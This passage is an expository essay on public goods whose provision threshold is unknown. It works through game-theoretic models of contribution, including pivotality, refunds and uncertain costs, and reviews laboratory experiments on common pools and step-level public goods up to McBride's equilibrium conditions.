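# Public goods with an unknown threshold: how uncertainty changes the incentive to contribute

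## Contributing toward a known threshold

A public good is something that everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they helped to pay for it, such as a lighthouse, clean air or a flood defence. Economists call such a good discrete if it is provided in full once total contributions reach a set level, called the threshold or provision point, and otherwise not at all. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) gives the example of a town beside a rising river, where a dike must be six feet high to hold the water back and work on a lower one is wasted. Some disasters can be avoided in the same way, except that people contribute restraint instead of labour, and the group escapes only if its members together hold back enough.

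Often nobody knows the threshold. In two examples from McBride's *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty* (2004), neighbours who want a traffic signal do not know how many requests City Hall needs to receive, and coup plotters do not know how large a faction will bring down the dictator. The theory of such cases starts from a simpler game in which everyone knows the threshold. Palfrey and Rosenthal first analysed that game in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (1984), and nearly all later work changes some part of it.

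### The basic game

Each of n players decides once, without seeing what the others choose, whether to contribute. A contribution costs c, and in the basic version nobody gets it back. If at least t players contribute, every player receives a benefit worth v, including those who paid nothing. The benefit v is larger than c, one contribution is never enough, and all players know n, c, v and t. Each player cares only about their own expected payoff.

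What a contribution achieves depends on how many of the other n − 1 players contribute.

| | Lost cause: t − 2 or fewer others contribute | Pivotal: exactly t − 1 others contribute | Redundant: t or more others contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | −c | v − c | v − c |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | v |

A player's contribution changes the outcome only in the middle column, where the group meets the threshold with it and misses without it. Economists call such a contribution pivotal. In a lost cause, the player pays and gets nothing, and a redundant contributor pays for a good that the group would have provided anyway.

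A player who does not know what the others will do has to weigh the columns by their probabilities. Call these ℓ for a lost cause, q for being pivotal and r for being redundant, with ℓ + q + r = 1. Then:

- contributing yields, on average, v(q + r) − c;
- withholding yields vr;
- the difference is vq − c.

A player contributes when q, the chance of being pivotal, is greater than the cost-value ratio c/v, withholds when q is smaller, and is indifferent when the two are equal. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 6, a player contributes if the chance of being pivotal is greater than one in six.

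The probability r has dropped out of the comparison, so a higher chance of success does not by itself make anyone more willing to contribute. A player who is almost sure that the good will be provided anyway has the same reason to withhold as one who is almost sure that it never will be. The rule also leaves out the benefit to other players because it assumes self-interest. A player who also cared about the others would in effect have a larger v and would contribute at a lower q.

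### Five players, three contributions

Suppose n = 5, t = 3, c = 1 and v = 6. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. With five players, it is easy to check every possible number of contributors.

| Contributors | Payoff to each contributor | Payoff to each non-contributor | Who gains by switching | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | nobody | 0 |
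| 1 | −1 | 0 | the contributor | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | everyone | −2 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | nobody | 27 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | any contributor | 26 |
| 5 | 5 | – | any contributor | 25 |

When three people contribute, any one of them who withdrew would leave only two contributors, saving 1 but losing 6. If either of the two who stay out joined, it would cost them 1 and bring them no extra benefit. Nobody gains by switching, and the sum of payoffs is as high as it can be.

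Each of the three is pivotal with certainty, even though no single contribution is enough to provide the good. Given the other two, each contribution determines whether the good is provided, regardless of who contributed last, so each contributor can weigh the full benefit of 6 against a cost of 1. This certainty depends on knowing that the threshold is three and that exactly two others are contributing. If a contributor is unsure of either, q falls below 1.

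As long as q equals 1, the cost-value ratio hardly matters. The same three people would still contribute if the cost rose from 1 to 5.90.

Zero contributors is also an equilibrium. A player who contributes alone pays 1 and gets nothing, because the good needs two more contributions. Everyone ends up with 0, although three contributions would have given each player 5 or 6.

There is a further difficulty inside the good equilibrium. Ten different trios can be drawn from five people, and every player would rather be one of the two who stay out. If the players cannot agree on a trio, each may have to guess. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, restate the Palfrey-Rosenthal game for players who all contribute with the same probability p, independently of one another. The chance that exactly t − 1 of the others contribute is then the binomial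 probability

q = C(n − 1, t − 1) · p^(t−1) · (1 − p)^(n−t),

where C(n − 1, t − 1) counts the ways to choose t − 1 people out of n − 1. In the five-player case this comes to 6p²(1 − p)². Players randomise only if they are indifferent, so q has to equal 1/6, and that happens at p ≈ 0.21 and at p ≈ 0.79.

Contributing is the better choice between those two values, 0.21 and 0.79. Below 0.21, the group is too likely to miss the threshold even with one more contribution, and above 0.79, it is too likely to reach the threshold without it. If players gradually shift toward whichever choice has been earning more, a group that starts above 0.21 moves toward 0.79, and a group that starts below it moves to zero. Nöldeke and Peña therefore class the higher equilibrium and the zero equilibrium as stable and the lower one as unstable. At 0.79, the five players reach the threshold about 93 per cent of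 the time and earn about 4.8 each on average, compared with 5.4 when exactly three contribute.

The cost-value ratio matters more here than it did for the trio, because q is never higher than 0.375, its value at p = 1/2. If the benefit falls from 6 to 2.5, c/v rises to 0.4 and there is no equilibrium in which the players contribute at random, although three people who knew that they were the three contributors would still pay. Nöldeke and Peña prove that, with the threshold fixed, adding players lowers both the chance of success and the average payoff in the best of these random equilibria. With a threshold of six and a cost-value ratio of 0.2, the only equilibrium of this kind in groups of more than 22 is the one in which nobody contributes.

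### Coordination games and prisoner's dilemmas

A public-good problem with a known threshold is not a prisoner's dilemma, though people often describe every public-good problem as one. A two-player example shows why. In both tables below, a contribution costs 4, and two contributions together give each player a benefit of 6. In the first table, the good grows with each contribution, so a single contribution gives each player a benefit of 3. In the second, a single contribution produces nothing. The row player's payoff comes first.

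**Prisoner's dilemma: each contribution adds 3 for both players**

| | Other contributes | Other withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Withhold | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

**Coordination game: nothing until both contribute**

| | Other contributes | Other withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 2, 2 | −4, 0 |
| Withhold | 0, −4 | 0, 0 |

In the first table, withholding yields 1 more than contributing, whatever the other player does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls this strict dominance. Neither player needs to guess what the other will do, so both withhold and get 0, though each would have got 2 if both had contributed. Mutual withholding is the only Nash equilibrium, and a promise to contribute would not help, because each player would gain by breaking it.

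In the second table, each player does best by matching the other's choice. Both contributing and both withholding are therefore equilibria, which makes this a coordination game. By the rule from the basic game, a player contributes only if they believe the other will contribute with a probability of at least c/v, which here is 4/6, or two thirds. If each player puts that probability at one half, both will withhold. Tabarrok describes such pessimism as self-fulfilling.

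He also uses a thought experiment to separate the two motives for withholding. In it, the townspeople would never knowingly free-ride on a neighbour, but they do not know this about each other. If they expect the dike to fail, they will still stay at home, since there is nobody to free-ride on and their work would be wasted. They would build the dike if they expected enough others to help, without any change in their morals.

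When the threshold is lower than the number of players, as in the five-player case, both motives are present. Voting is the usual example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an electorate of 25 people who all favour a proposal that needs 13 votes. For each of them, voting is worthwhile only if exactly 12 others vote. A supporter with a fair idea of the turnout may find the chance of this high enough to justify voting. If supporters have very little idea of the turnout, the chance is small whatever their estimate, so staying at home is always the better choice and the payoffs are again those of a prisoner's dilemma. Whether the players face a coordination game therefore depends on what they know as well as on the good being all-or-nothing.

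### Refunds, and contributions of any size

Palfrey and Rosenthal studied yes-or-no contributions under two rules, one with no refund and one in which contributors get their money back if the group falls short. They found that the efficient number of contributors is an equilibrium under both rules. The refund does not remove the inefficient equilibria. Every no-refund equilibrium in which players do not randomise remains an equilibrium with a refund, and new ones can appear. In the five-player case, a single contributor becomes an equilibrium with a refund, because that player gets the money back and has no reason to withdraw, while no other player can reach the threshold by also contributing. Refunds do help when players randomise. For each random equilibrium without a refund, Palfrey and Rosenthal found a corresponding one with a refund and more expected contributors.

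People can usually choose how much money to give. In *Provision of Public Goods*, Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) let each neighbour offer any sum toward a streetlight. The collector builds it if the offers cover its cost and otherwise returns the money. Suppose the streetlight costs 1 and each of two neighbours values it at 0.6. Any pair of offers that adds up to exactly 1, with neither above 0.6, is an equilibrium, such as 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.6 and 0.4. A neighbour who offered a little less would lose the streetlight, and one who offered more would pay extra for no benefit. Because the offers exactly cover the cost, every contributor is pivotal, as in the trio.

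Two offers of zero are also an equilibrium, because a neighbour acting alone would have to pay 1 for a streetlight worth 0.6 to them. With offers of 0.1 and 0.3, neither neighbour gains by covering the shortfall, since their total payment would be 0.7 or 0.9.

Bagnoli and Lipman argue that these failures are fragile. They first eliminate every dominated offer, meaning one that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. This rules out offers above 0.6, which can only buy the streetlight at a loss. They then require that each remaining choice still be a best reply when the other player occasionally makes a mistake. Since neither neighbour now offers more than 0.6, an offer below 0.4 can never bring the total to 1, but a somewhat larger one might, so the low offers are eliminated too. Whenever the streetlight is worth more to the group than it costs, the outcomes that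 remain are exactly the efficient ones in which nobody pays more than their own valuation. The first step is necessary because, without it, a neighbour's most likely mistake could be to pay the whole 1, and an offer of zero would remain the best reply to that.

How reassuring this result is depends on how far one trusts people to reason that way about each other's mistakes. Tabarrok knew the result but still saw a problem. If a contract goes ahead only when everyone agrees to contribute, he pointed out, the town floods if even one person fails to agree, perhaps by mistake. He proposed paying everyone who signed a small sum if the contract fails, so that even people who expect it to fail have a reason to sign. With a refund alone, a known threshold makes efficient provision possible but does not guarantee it.

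A refund matters more when contributors don't know how much the others value the good. *Discrete Public Goods with Incomplete Information* (Menezes, Monteiro and Temimi, 1998) works through a case in which two people each value the good at either 0 or 1, with equal chances, and each knows only their own value. If the good costs 1.5 and contributions are refundable, there is an equilibrium in which anyone who values the good offers 0.75, so the pair gets it whenever both want it. Without a refund, a person who offers 0.75 can expect a benefit of only 0.5, because the other person gives nothing half the time. Nobody will then offer more than 0.5, and since two such offers cannot reach 1.5, both people give nothing. In the laboratory experiments the paper cites, by Bagnoli and McKee (1991) and Cadsby and Maynes (1997), groups reached the threshold more often when they could get their money back.

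Bagnoli and Lipman call their assumption of complete information very strong. They expected the single-streetlight result to survive small departures from it, since each of the efficient equilibria lies close to an equilibrium of a game with slightly less information. But the neighbours in their model always know what the streetlight costs. Nitzan and Romano (1990) showed in *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* that an unknown threshold can eliminate the efficient equilibrium.

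## Money contributions toward an uncertain cost, 1990 to 2010

When neighbours know the price of a streetlight, their offers can add up to exactly that price, which makes every offer pivotal. Shmuel Nitzan and Richard Romano's *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* examines what happens when people have to give knowing only how likely each possible cost is. The project goes ahead if their gifts turn out to cover the cost. *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2014) recounts the case that Nitzan and Romano had in mind, a firm fighting a lawsuit that will set a precedent for others. The firm is more likely to win if it spends more, but no fixed sum guarantees a win.

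### The return on one more euro

Let C be the total of all gifts and F(C) the probability that the cost is no higher than C, which is also the chance that the group gets the good. The density f(C) is the slope of F. It gives, roughly, the probability that the cost lies within the next euro above C. Each of n people values the good at v. Suppose for now that nobody gets a gift back if the total falls short. (Nitzan and Romano's own model has refunds, which change the rule in a way described further on.) A person who gives g can then expect

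v·F(C) − g.

One more euro raises the chance of success by about f(C), so it returns about v·f(C) to the giver on average. Giving it pays if v·f(C) is greater than 1. This is the pivotal rule from the basic game applied to a very small contribution, with f(C) as the chance that the euro is pivotal and 1/v as its cost-value ratio.

The same euro also brings v·f(C) to each of the other people, so the group's return is n·v·f(C). If f(C) falls as C rises, people stop giving when f(C) = 1/v, but the group would do best if they continued until f(C) = 1/(nv). With ten people, they stop when the next euro is still ten times as likely to be pivotal as it needs to be for the group to break even.

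Suppose ten people each value the good at €20 (n = 10, v = €20), so it is worth €200 to the group. The cost averages €100 and is equally likely to fall anywhere between €95 and €105, which gives a density of 1/10. Within this range, one more euro raises the chance of success by ten percentage points and the giver's expected benefit by €2. If each person gives €10.50, the good is certain to be funded and everyone gains €9.50. Anyone who gave €1 less would save that euro but lose €2 in expected benefit, so full funding is an equilibrium. Giving nothing is also an equilibrium, as it is when the cost is known.

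If the cost can instead lie anywhere between €80 and €120, the average is still €100, but the density falls to 1/40 and each euro returns an expected €0.50 to its giver. If all ten people plan to give €12, the good is guaranteed and each gains €8. But someone who gives nothing instead can expect €14, because the remaining €108 is enough in 70 per cent of cases. Everyone has the same reason to withdraw, and the only equilibrium is for nobody to give. Yet each euro inside the range would return an expected €5 to the group, and full funding would leave the group €80 better off than no funding.

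In this example, giving collapses when the range of possible thresholds is wider than €20, because meeting the threshold for certain is no longer an equilibrium. The cutoff is €20 because the density is 1 divided by the width of the range and the good is worth €20 to each person (v = 20). The group as a whole would want to fund the good fully at any range narrower than €200, so when the width is between €20 and €200, full funding is worthwhile but nobody gives.

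Widening the range far enough also changes the kind of game people are in. With a range of 95 to 105, they face a coordination game, as they would with a known threshold. With 80 to 120, they face a prisoner's dilemma, because no gift returns more than half of what it costs, whatever the others do. The good is still all-or-nothing, but each euro now slightly raises the chance of getting it. Barbieri and Malueg show that if F(C) stands for the quantity of a good that comes in any amount, Nitzan and Romano's game is a special case of the standard model of such goods, which Bergstrom, Blume and Varian published in 1986. Underprovision is a familiar result in that model.

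### Why a little uncertainty can be enough

A uniform distribution ends abruptly at its upper limit. At €104.99 in the narrow example, the next cent is as likely to be pivotal as any other, so people give right up to €105. In most cost estimates, the density instead tapers toward zero, with very high costs less likely than moderately high ones.

Suppose that the cost still lies between €95 and €105, but its density rises linearly to a peak at €100 and then falls linearly to zero at €105. People now stop giving at €103.75, where a further euro would return exactly €1 to the giver, and the collection fails about 3 per cent of the time. The group would do best to continue to almost €104.88, which would cut the chance of failure to about 0.03 per cent. Narrowing the range doesn't remove the gap, because a density that falls to zero must drop below 1/v shortly before it gets there. This is why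 a good can be underprovided with arbitrarily little uncertainty, as Nitzan and Romano found for some distributions. They also found that a good is always underprovided when there is enough uncertainty.

The loss can be very small, however. If the range in the tapering example shrinks to 99 to 101, the collection fails about once in 800 attempts. Some uncertainty can also raise contributions, because people who want to be sure of the good have to cover the highest possible cost. As a uniform range widens from a known €100 toward the dividing line, that maximum rises, and the equilibrium total rises with it from €100 to €110. Past the dividing line, the total drops to zero.

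McBride's 2004 working paper, which is mainly about yes-or-no contributions, draws a different conclusion about money. It claims that if people can give any amount, the equilibrium is always efficient, and they will cover the highest possible cost whenever they can afford it. The paper argues that as a contribution is repeatedly halved, its cost-value ratio shrinks toward zero while the density f(C) stays the same, so someone should always be willing to give a little more.

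But a smaller gift is also less likely to be pivotal. Half a euro covers half as many possible costs as a whole euro, so the amount given and the chance of tipping the outcome both halve, and the comparison between v·f(C) and 1 is the same for a gift of any size. If the argument were right, the group in the 80-to-120 example would raise €120. But each cent adds 0.025 percentage points to the chance of success, which is worth half a cent to the person who gives it. The claim also conflicts with Nitzan and Romano's own summary of their results, in which they report that often every Nash equilibrium underprovides the good. In the published article on the same experiment, *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games*, McBride (2010) drops the claim and describes the earlier theory as often finding inefficient equilibria. The error doesn't affect his results on yes-or-no contributions.

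### What people expect of each other

The models so far assume that each person knows what the others give, but in a real collection people have to guess. Suleiman (1997), in *Provision of step-level public goods under uncertainty*, set out three models of how people decide what to give and derived each model's predictions for a uniformly distributed threshold. The strategic model treats contributors as players in a game, as Nitzan and Romano do. In the subjective expected value model, each person chooses the gift that looks best given their own beliefs. In the cooperative model, people act with the group in mind.

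These ways of thinking can lead people to give very different amounts. In the 80-to-120 example, strategic players give nothing. Someone who instead asks which gift would be best if all ten people gave the same amount will count each euro they give as adding ten euros to the pot. This raises the return they calculate on a euro from €0.50 to €5, so they will give €12.

A person who acts on beliefs decides whether to give by considering the gap between the cost and everyone else's gifts, so uncertainty about the gifts can reduce contributions as much as uncertainty about the cost. Suppose the cost is known to be €100, but the others might together give anything from €60 to €100, with every total equally likely. The gap is then equally likely to be anything from nothing to €40, so a further euro has one chance in 40 of closing it, and the expected return is again €0.50. Knowing the exact cost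 would not make this person give. Experiments can test which model describes people best, and Suleiman and two colleagues ran one in 2001.

### What refunds repair

In Nitzan and Romano's own model, people pay only if the project goes ahead. In the notation used here, the payoff that Barbieri and Malueg quote from their article is

(v − g)·F(C).

With a refund, one more euro changes the giver's expected payoff by (v − g)·f(C) − F(C). The refund lowers the expected cost of that euro from 1 to F(C), because the giver pays it only if the project succeeds. But it also reduces the giver's gain from success from v to v − g, because the giver gets g back if the project fails. A refund therefore strengthens the incentive to give when the chance of failure, 1 − F(C), is greater than g·f(C), and weakens it when that chance is smaller.

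The table applies both rules to the ten-person example with a uniform cost. If there are several equilibria, it shows the one with the highest total.

| Possible cost | Total given, no refunds | Chance of success | Total given, refunds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly €100 | €100 | 100% | €100 | 100% |
| €98 to €102 | €102 | 100% | €102 | 100% |
| €95 to €105 | €105 | 100% | €104.50 | 95% |
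| €92 to €108 | €108 | 100% | €101.80 | 61% |
| €80 to €120 | €0 | 0% | €90.90 | 27% |
| €50 to €150 | €0 | 0% | €63.60 | 14% |

Refunds prevent the collapse. When the cost can range from €80 to €120, each person offers about €9.09, and the group gets the good roughly one time in four instead of never. Each person still has an incentive to leave the last part of the cost to others, and can expect to gain only about €3, compared with €8 with full funding.

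With a narrower range, refunds make matters worse. When the range is €95 to €105, a person who has offered €10.50 gains €9.50 if the project succeeds. Their last euro raises the chance of success by ten percentage points, which is worth only €0.95 to them, and they are now certain to pay that euro. They therefore offer slightly less, and so does everybody else. Refunds lower the dividing line from €20 to about €9.50. In the tapering version of the same range, they raise the chance of failure from 3 per cent to about 11 per cent. An organiser who is fairly sure of the cost may therefore raise more by keeping the money even if the project fails, provided that people trust each other to give. If they don't, a refund at least returns their money when the project fails.

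When the price was known, Bagnoli and Lipman's two neighbours could split it in many ways, each of them an equilibrium. Under the refund rule with an uncertain cost, people who value the good equally must offer equal amounts in any equilibrium where success is possible but uncertain. Anyone offering less than the others would have more to gain from success and would want to offer more. Giving nothing can also be an equilibrium, though it leaves everyone worse off. It disappears once the range of possible costs is wide enough to include some that one person would gladly pay alone. If the cost in the example might be as low as €10, somebody would offer a little more than €10 even if nobody else gave anything. This fits Barbieri and Malueg's summary of Nitzan and Romano's result, that enough uncertainty leaves only one equilibrium and makes it inefficient.

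A related remedy is to return any money collected beyond the actual cost. McBride notes that this can remove the risk of overpaying, as refunds when the group collects too little remove the risk of paying for nothing, but that each person would still prefer others to pay. Neither remedy works well for contributions of time and effort, which are hard to return.

### Private valuations

People who give to a public project rarely know how much it is worth to the others. Menezes and colleagues showed that this uncertainty alone can make a collection without refunds fail, even when the cost is known. *Threshold uncertainty in the private-information subscription game* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2009; final version 2010) models this uncertainty together with an unknown cost. Each person knows only their own valuation, and the collector returns the money if the offers fall short of the cost.

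Adding a second unknown, the cost, makes the problem simpler to solve. With a known cost, a contributor needs to know how likely the others are to reach each possible total. If every cost from zero up to some maximum is equally likely, each additional euro raises the chance of success by the same amount, so a contributor needs to know only the average total the others will give. The best offer is half the difference between one's own valuation and that average, or nothing if the difference is negative. Barbieri and Malueg prove that there is exactly one equilibrium for any number of people, even if their valuations come from different distributions, whereas models with a known cost usually have many.

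In one worked example, two people each have a valuation equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the good's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. On average, each person offers about 0.17, and anyone who values the good at less than 0.17 offers nothing. The good is worth its cost to the pair half of the time, but they get it only 17 per cent of the time, or about a third as often as they should. Even two people who both value the good at 1 offer only about 0.41 each, so they never get it if it costs more than 0.83, although it is worth 2 to them.

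Barbieri and Malueg conclude that free riding, rather than secrecy about valuations, is the main reason people contribute too little. Even if both people were known to value the good at one half, each would offer one sixth, and they would get the good in only a third of the cases in which they should. Greater uncertainty about valuations raises the average offer, because an unusually high valuation leads to a larger offer while an unusually low one can't push an offer below zero. If each person is equally likely to value the good at 0 or 1, for example, the average offer rises to 0.2.

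Money from outside the group raises the total, but by less than the amount added. In a group of two, when an outside authority adds a euro, the members together cut their own offers by less than 67 cents. Adding a member also raises the total, although each existing member gives less. Asking everyone for the same fixed sum does no better than letting people choose how much to give. With two people, a fixed sum of about 0.41 does exactly as well as free choice, and any other sum does worse.

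Some underprovision might be unavoidable when people can misstate their valuations, so Barbieri and Malueg also compare the refund game with schemes that give nobody a reason to lie. They prove that, for any number of people and any distribution of valuations, some such scheme would leave no participant worse off, whatever their valuation, and make at least some better off. Laussel and Palfrey had found cases with a known cost in which no scheme could improve on the refund game in this way.

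The proof assumes that the cost is equally likely to be any amount from zero to a maximum that is at least the sum of the highest possible valuations, which Barbieri and Malueg acknowledge is a special case. This assumption also makes the cost very uncertain, so the theorem doesn't cover groups that can estimate it closely. In the ten-person example, where valuations are known, refunds still allowed full funding when the cost lay between €98 and €102.

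## First laboratory tests, 1995 to 2004

Suleiman's three models make different predictions about how people behave when nobody knows the threshold. Before experimenters tested this with contributions, they had studied a related problem in which people take from a common pool, such as a fishery or an electricity supply, without knowing how much it holds. In that problem, taking less is the equivalent of contributing.

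### Taking from a pool of unknown size

*Uncertainty in social dilemmas* (de Kwaadsteniet, 2007) describes the usual set-up. A group receives a pool of money, and each member privately asks for some of it. If the requests total no more than the pool, everyone gets what they asked for. Otherwise nobody gets anything.

A game in which people request amounts from a pool is another form of Nitzan and Romano's refund game, with a person's request in place of v − g, the giver's gain if the project succeeds. Total gifts in the refund game fell once the range of possible costs became wide, so requests from a pool should rise.

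*Common pool resource dilemmas under uncertainty* (Budescu, Rapoport and Suleiman, 1995) gives the equilibria for a pool that is equally likely to be any size between two limits. The solution covers requests made simultaneously or in turn and allows for different attitudes to risk. Two experiments with groups of five supported the main qualitative predictions.

The simplest case is one in which everyone asks at once and wants to win as much as possible on average. If the pool holds between a and b coins and the requests add up to R, a person who asks for r can expect

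r·(b − R)/(b − a),

as long as R is at least a. Asking for another coin pays while r is smaller than b − R, the gap between the total and the upper limit. In a group of five, each person then asks for b/6. The table applies this to the three pools that de Kwaadsteniet later used, all with an average of 500 coins.

| Coins in the pool | Each person's request | Chance the pool is large enough | Average winnings per person |
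|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 500 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| 400 to 600 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 100 to 900 | 150 | 19% | 28 |

Requests depend on the upper limit, so they can rise even when the average size of the pool stays the same. The group would do better if each person asked for 80 coins in the second case, an amount certain to be there, and 90 in the third. A little uncertainty lowers requests. If the pool holds between 480 and 520 coins, each person asks for only 96, because the extra coins aren't worth the risk of losing everything. In *The Effect of Environmental Uncertainty on the Tragedy of the Commons*, Aflaki later used a more general model and also found conditions under which people take less as uncertainty grows.

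De Kwaadsteniet presented 126 students at Leiden University with pools of coins whose size was either known or uncertain. The students believed they were in groups of five. Each coin was worth one cent, and an equal share of the known pool was €1. Students requested more when the pool's size was more uncertain. However, the other group members did not exist, and every student received €7.25 regardless of their requests.

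### Optimism and self-interest

Rational players would take more from a pool of very uncertain size even if they judged its size correctly. In *Overharvesting of resources of unknown size*, Gustafsson, Biel and Gärling (1999) tested whether people also misjudge the size. They compared guesses with requests, and requests made alone with requests made alongside others. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates guessed the size of a pool, which was drawn from a narrow or a wide range. Three other groups of 20 requested a share of the pool. In one group, the outcome of a request depended only on the pool's size. In the other two, it also depended on the requests of four strangers, who were real for one group and imaginary for the other.

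Guesses and requests both rose with uncertainty, and requests rose more, whether or not other people were drawing on the pool. This is hard to explain by strategy alone. Someone drawing alone who wants the highest average winnings should never request more than the pool's average size. With the ranges in the table, that person would request 400 coins in the narrower case and 450 in the wider one, an increase of 12.5%, while each member of a group of five would increase their request by 50%. If strategy were the main cause, the effect should have been much larger in groups.

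Gustafsson and colleagues considered three other explanations:

- a perceptual bias, which makes people overestimate a quantity when its possible values are widely spread;
- optimism, which leads them to act as if the unknown quantity were as large as they would like it to be;
- self-serving use of doubt, which lets them take more than their share because nobody can say exactly how much is too much.

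A perceptual bias would explain why the guesses rose, but not why the requests rose by more. If people use doubt to serve themselves, it should matter most when there are others to take from. In a second experiment, with 60 more students, uncertainty about the others did not change the effect of an uncertain pool. Gustafsson and colleagues therefore favoured optimism as the explanation, with some support for a perceptual bias. De Kwaadsteniet, however, treats their results as refuting perceptual bias.

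The same three researchers tested optimism in another way in *Outcome-desirability bias in resource management problems* (1999). They showed students a series of numbers representing the past sizes of a pool, either one after another or all at once. One group of 16 estimated the size of the pool with no money at stake, and two more groups of 16 asked for money from it. The estimates did not change with uncertainty. But students who saw the numbers one at a time asked for more money when the numbers varied widely. The researchers attribute this to selective recall, in which people with money at stake remember the large numbers better.

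These experiments support optimism as an explanation, but they do less to rule out self-interest. With 16 or 20 people in each condition, they could easily have missed a modest effect of other people's presence. De Kwaadsteniet also found signs of self-interest after sorting the Leiden students by how they divided points between themselves and a stranger. When the size of a pool is known, an equal share is both fair and profitable, so generous and selfish people have the same reason to ask for it. When the size is unknown, nobody knows what an equal share is, so De Kwaadsteniet expected the two kinds of people to differ more. Uncertainty did affect their requests differently, though the effect was small. Optimism about the pool does not explain this difference, since both kinds of people would benefit from a large pool.

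### Giving toward an unknown threshold

In *Public good provision under environmental and social uncertainty*, Wit and Wilke (1998) extended the pool research to public goods, where giving too little resembles taking too much from a pool. They varied how much people knew about the threshold and about each other's likely cooperation. An uncertain threshold reduced cooperation only when people were also very uncertain about the others, so better information about either could offset the harm. Wit and Wilke had predicted this from social comparison theory, according to which people who are unsure what to do take their cue from others.

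A short summary can easily omit this condition. McBride's mentions only that contributions in the experiment were lower when threshold uncertainty was higher. The condition also matters for the explanation, because people who only calculate their chance of being pivotal can produce the same pattern. The table gives one player's chance of being pivotal when five players each decide whether to contribute.

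| | Threshold is 3 | Threshold is 2, 3 or 4, equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two others contribute | 1 | 0.33 |
| Each of the four others contributes with probability one half | 0.38 | 0.29 |

With a cost-value ratio of 0.3, the player contributes unless both the threshold and the others' choices are uncertain, which matches Wit and Wilke's result. With a ratio of 0.5, the player contributes only when both are known. At this ratio, an uncertain threshold stops the player from contributing only when the others' choices are known, the reverse of what Wit and Wilke found. Their result could therefore come from social comparison, from a calculation of one's own importance, or from both.

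Au (2004) also found lower contributions under wider threshold uncertainty, in an experiment that McBride describes as sequential, with people contributing in turn. The order can affect how important a contribution seems, because a late contributor who can see what has already been given may know that the good depends on them. Psychologists call this perceived importance criticality, and it is close to what economists mean by being pivotal. Au, Chen and Komorita (1998), in *A probabilistic model of criticality in a sequential public good dilemma*, credit Rapoport with showing in 1987 that criticality has an important effect on contributions.

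People who feel that their contribution is critical may, however, have motives other than self-interest. Three studies reported in *Perceived Criticality and Contributions in Public Good Dilemmas* support the view that feeling critical also makes people feel responsible for what happens to the others. Caring about the others in effect raises v, but threshold uncertainty would still weaken the motive to contribute by making people less sure that the outcome depends on them.

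### Low and high average thresholds

In 2001 Suleiman, Budescu and Rapoport published an experiment in which more uncertainty about the threshold sometimes raised contributions. In *Provision of step‐level public goods with continuous contribution* (1992), Suleiman and Rapoport had studied groups of five with known thresholds. They found that giving depended on the threshold and that people gave more when they could choose any amount than when they had to give all or nothing. The 2001 experiment also let people choose any amount, but made the threshold uncertain. It varied the degree of uncertainty and used either a low or a high average threshold.

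As uncertainty increased, people gave more when the average threshold was low and less when the average threshold was high, but the decrease was not statistically significant. McBride's 2004 working paper reports the two results as equal and opposite, which makes the evidence for a decrease sound stronger than it is.

The experimenters also asked people what they expected the others to give, recording both the average they expected and how widely they thought contributions might vary. Suleiman's subjective expected value model depends on such beliefs. Both the expected average and the expected variation rose with threshold uncertainty, whether the average threshold was low or high. People's own giving rose along with what they expected from others when the average threshold was low, but not when it was high.

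Suleiman, Budescu and Rapoport found that the cooperative model described contributions better than the subjective expected value model. They concluded that people who are unsure about each other coordinate without communicating by following rules of fairness, such as dividing a pool equally.

Cooperative reasoning can also explain why the average threshold matters. Suppose that each of five people has €10 and will receive another €9 if the group reaches the threshold, and that each asks which gift would be best if everyone gave the same amount. If the threshold is known to be €20, they give €4 each. If it can be anything from €10 to €30, they give €6 each to be sure of reaching it, and still gain €3. If the threshold is known to be €40, they give €8 each and gain €1. But if it can be anything from €30 to €50, they would each have to give €10 to be sure of receiving €9, and no smaller gift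 is worthwhile either, so they give nothing. Uncertainty thus raises contributions when the average threshold is low and eliminates them when it is high. People in the experiment reacted much less sharply, perhaps because they differed in how they reasoned.

The rise in contributions at the low average also counts against the other explanations. As the range widens, optimists should assume a low threshold and give less, and so should people who use doubt as an excuse. Most people who consider whether their own gift will decide the outcome should also give less, since a euro is usually less likely to be decisive when both the threshold and the others' gifts are harder to predict. This last prediction is uncertain because people also expected the others to give more, which can move the group closer to the threshold or further past it. At the high average, people expected more from others without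 giving more themselves, which looks like free riding, but the fall in contributions was insignificant and so is weak evidence of it.

Optimism may still matter in common pools. Someone who asks for too much from a pool is hoping that it is large, while someone who gives more to a public good may be guarding against a high threshold. Evidence that people take too much from an uncertain pool therefore does not show that they will give too little toward an uncertain threshold.

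None of the early contribution experiments varied both the value of the good and the uncertainty about the threshold, as McBride noted when he introduced the first experiment that did. They therefore could not show when uncertainty raises contributions and when it lowers them. In the five-person example with an average threshold of €40, uncertainty reduces each contribution from €8 to nothing if the good is worth €9 to each person. If the good is worth €20, the same uncertainty raises each contribution from €8 to €10.

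## When more uncertainty raises contributions: McBride's result, 2004 to 2010

The effect of uncertainty depends on the value of the good even when players care only about their own payoffs instead of reasoning as a group. McBride proved this for yes-or-no contributions in a 2004 working paper. He published the theory in 2006 and the experiment in 2010.

### How many people contribute

The game is the basic one without refunds, except that players know only the probability f(x) that the threshold is exactly x. Two conditions must hold for C of the n players to contribute in equilibrium.

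1. Contributors want to stay in. Each of them sees C − 1 others contributing, so their own contribution changes the outcome only if the threshold is exactly C. By the pivotal rule, they stay in if f(C) ≥ c/v.
2. Everyone else wants to stay out. Each of them sees C others contributing, so joining would change the outcome only if the threshold is exactly C + 1. They stay out if f(C + 1) ≤ c/v.

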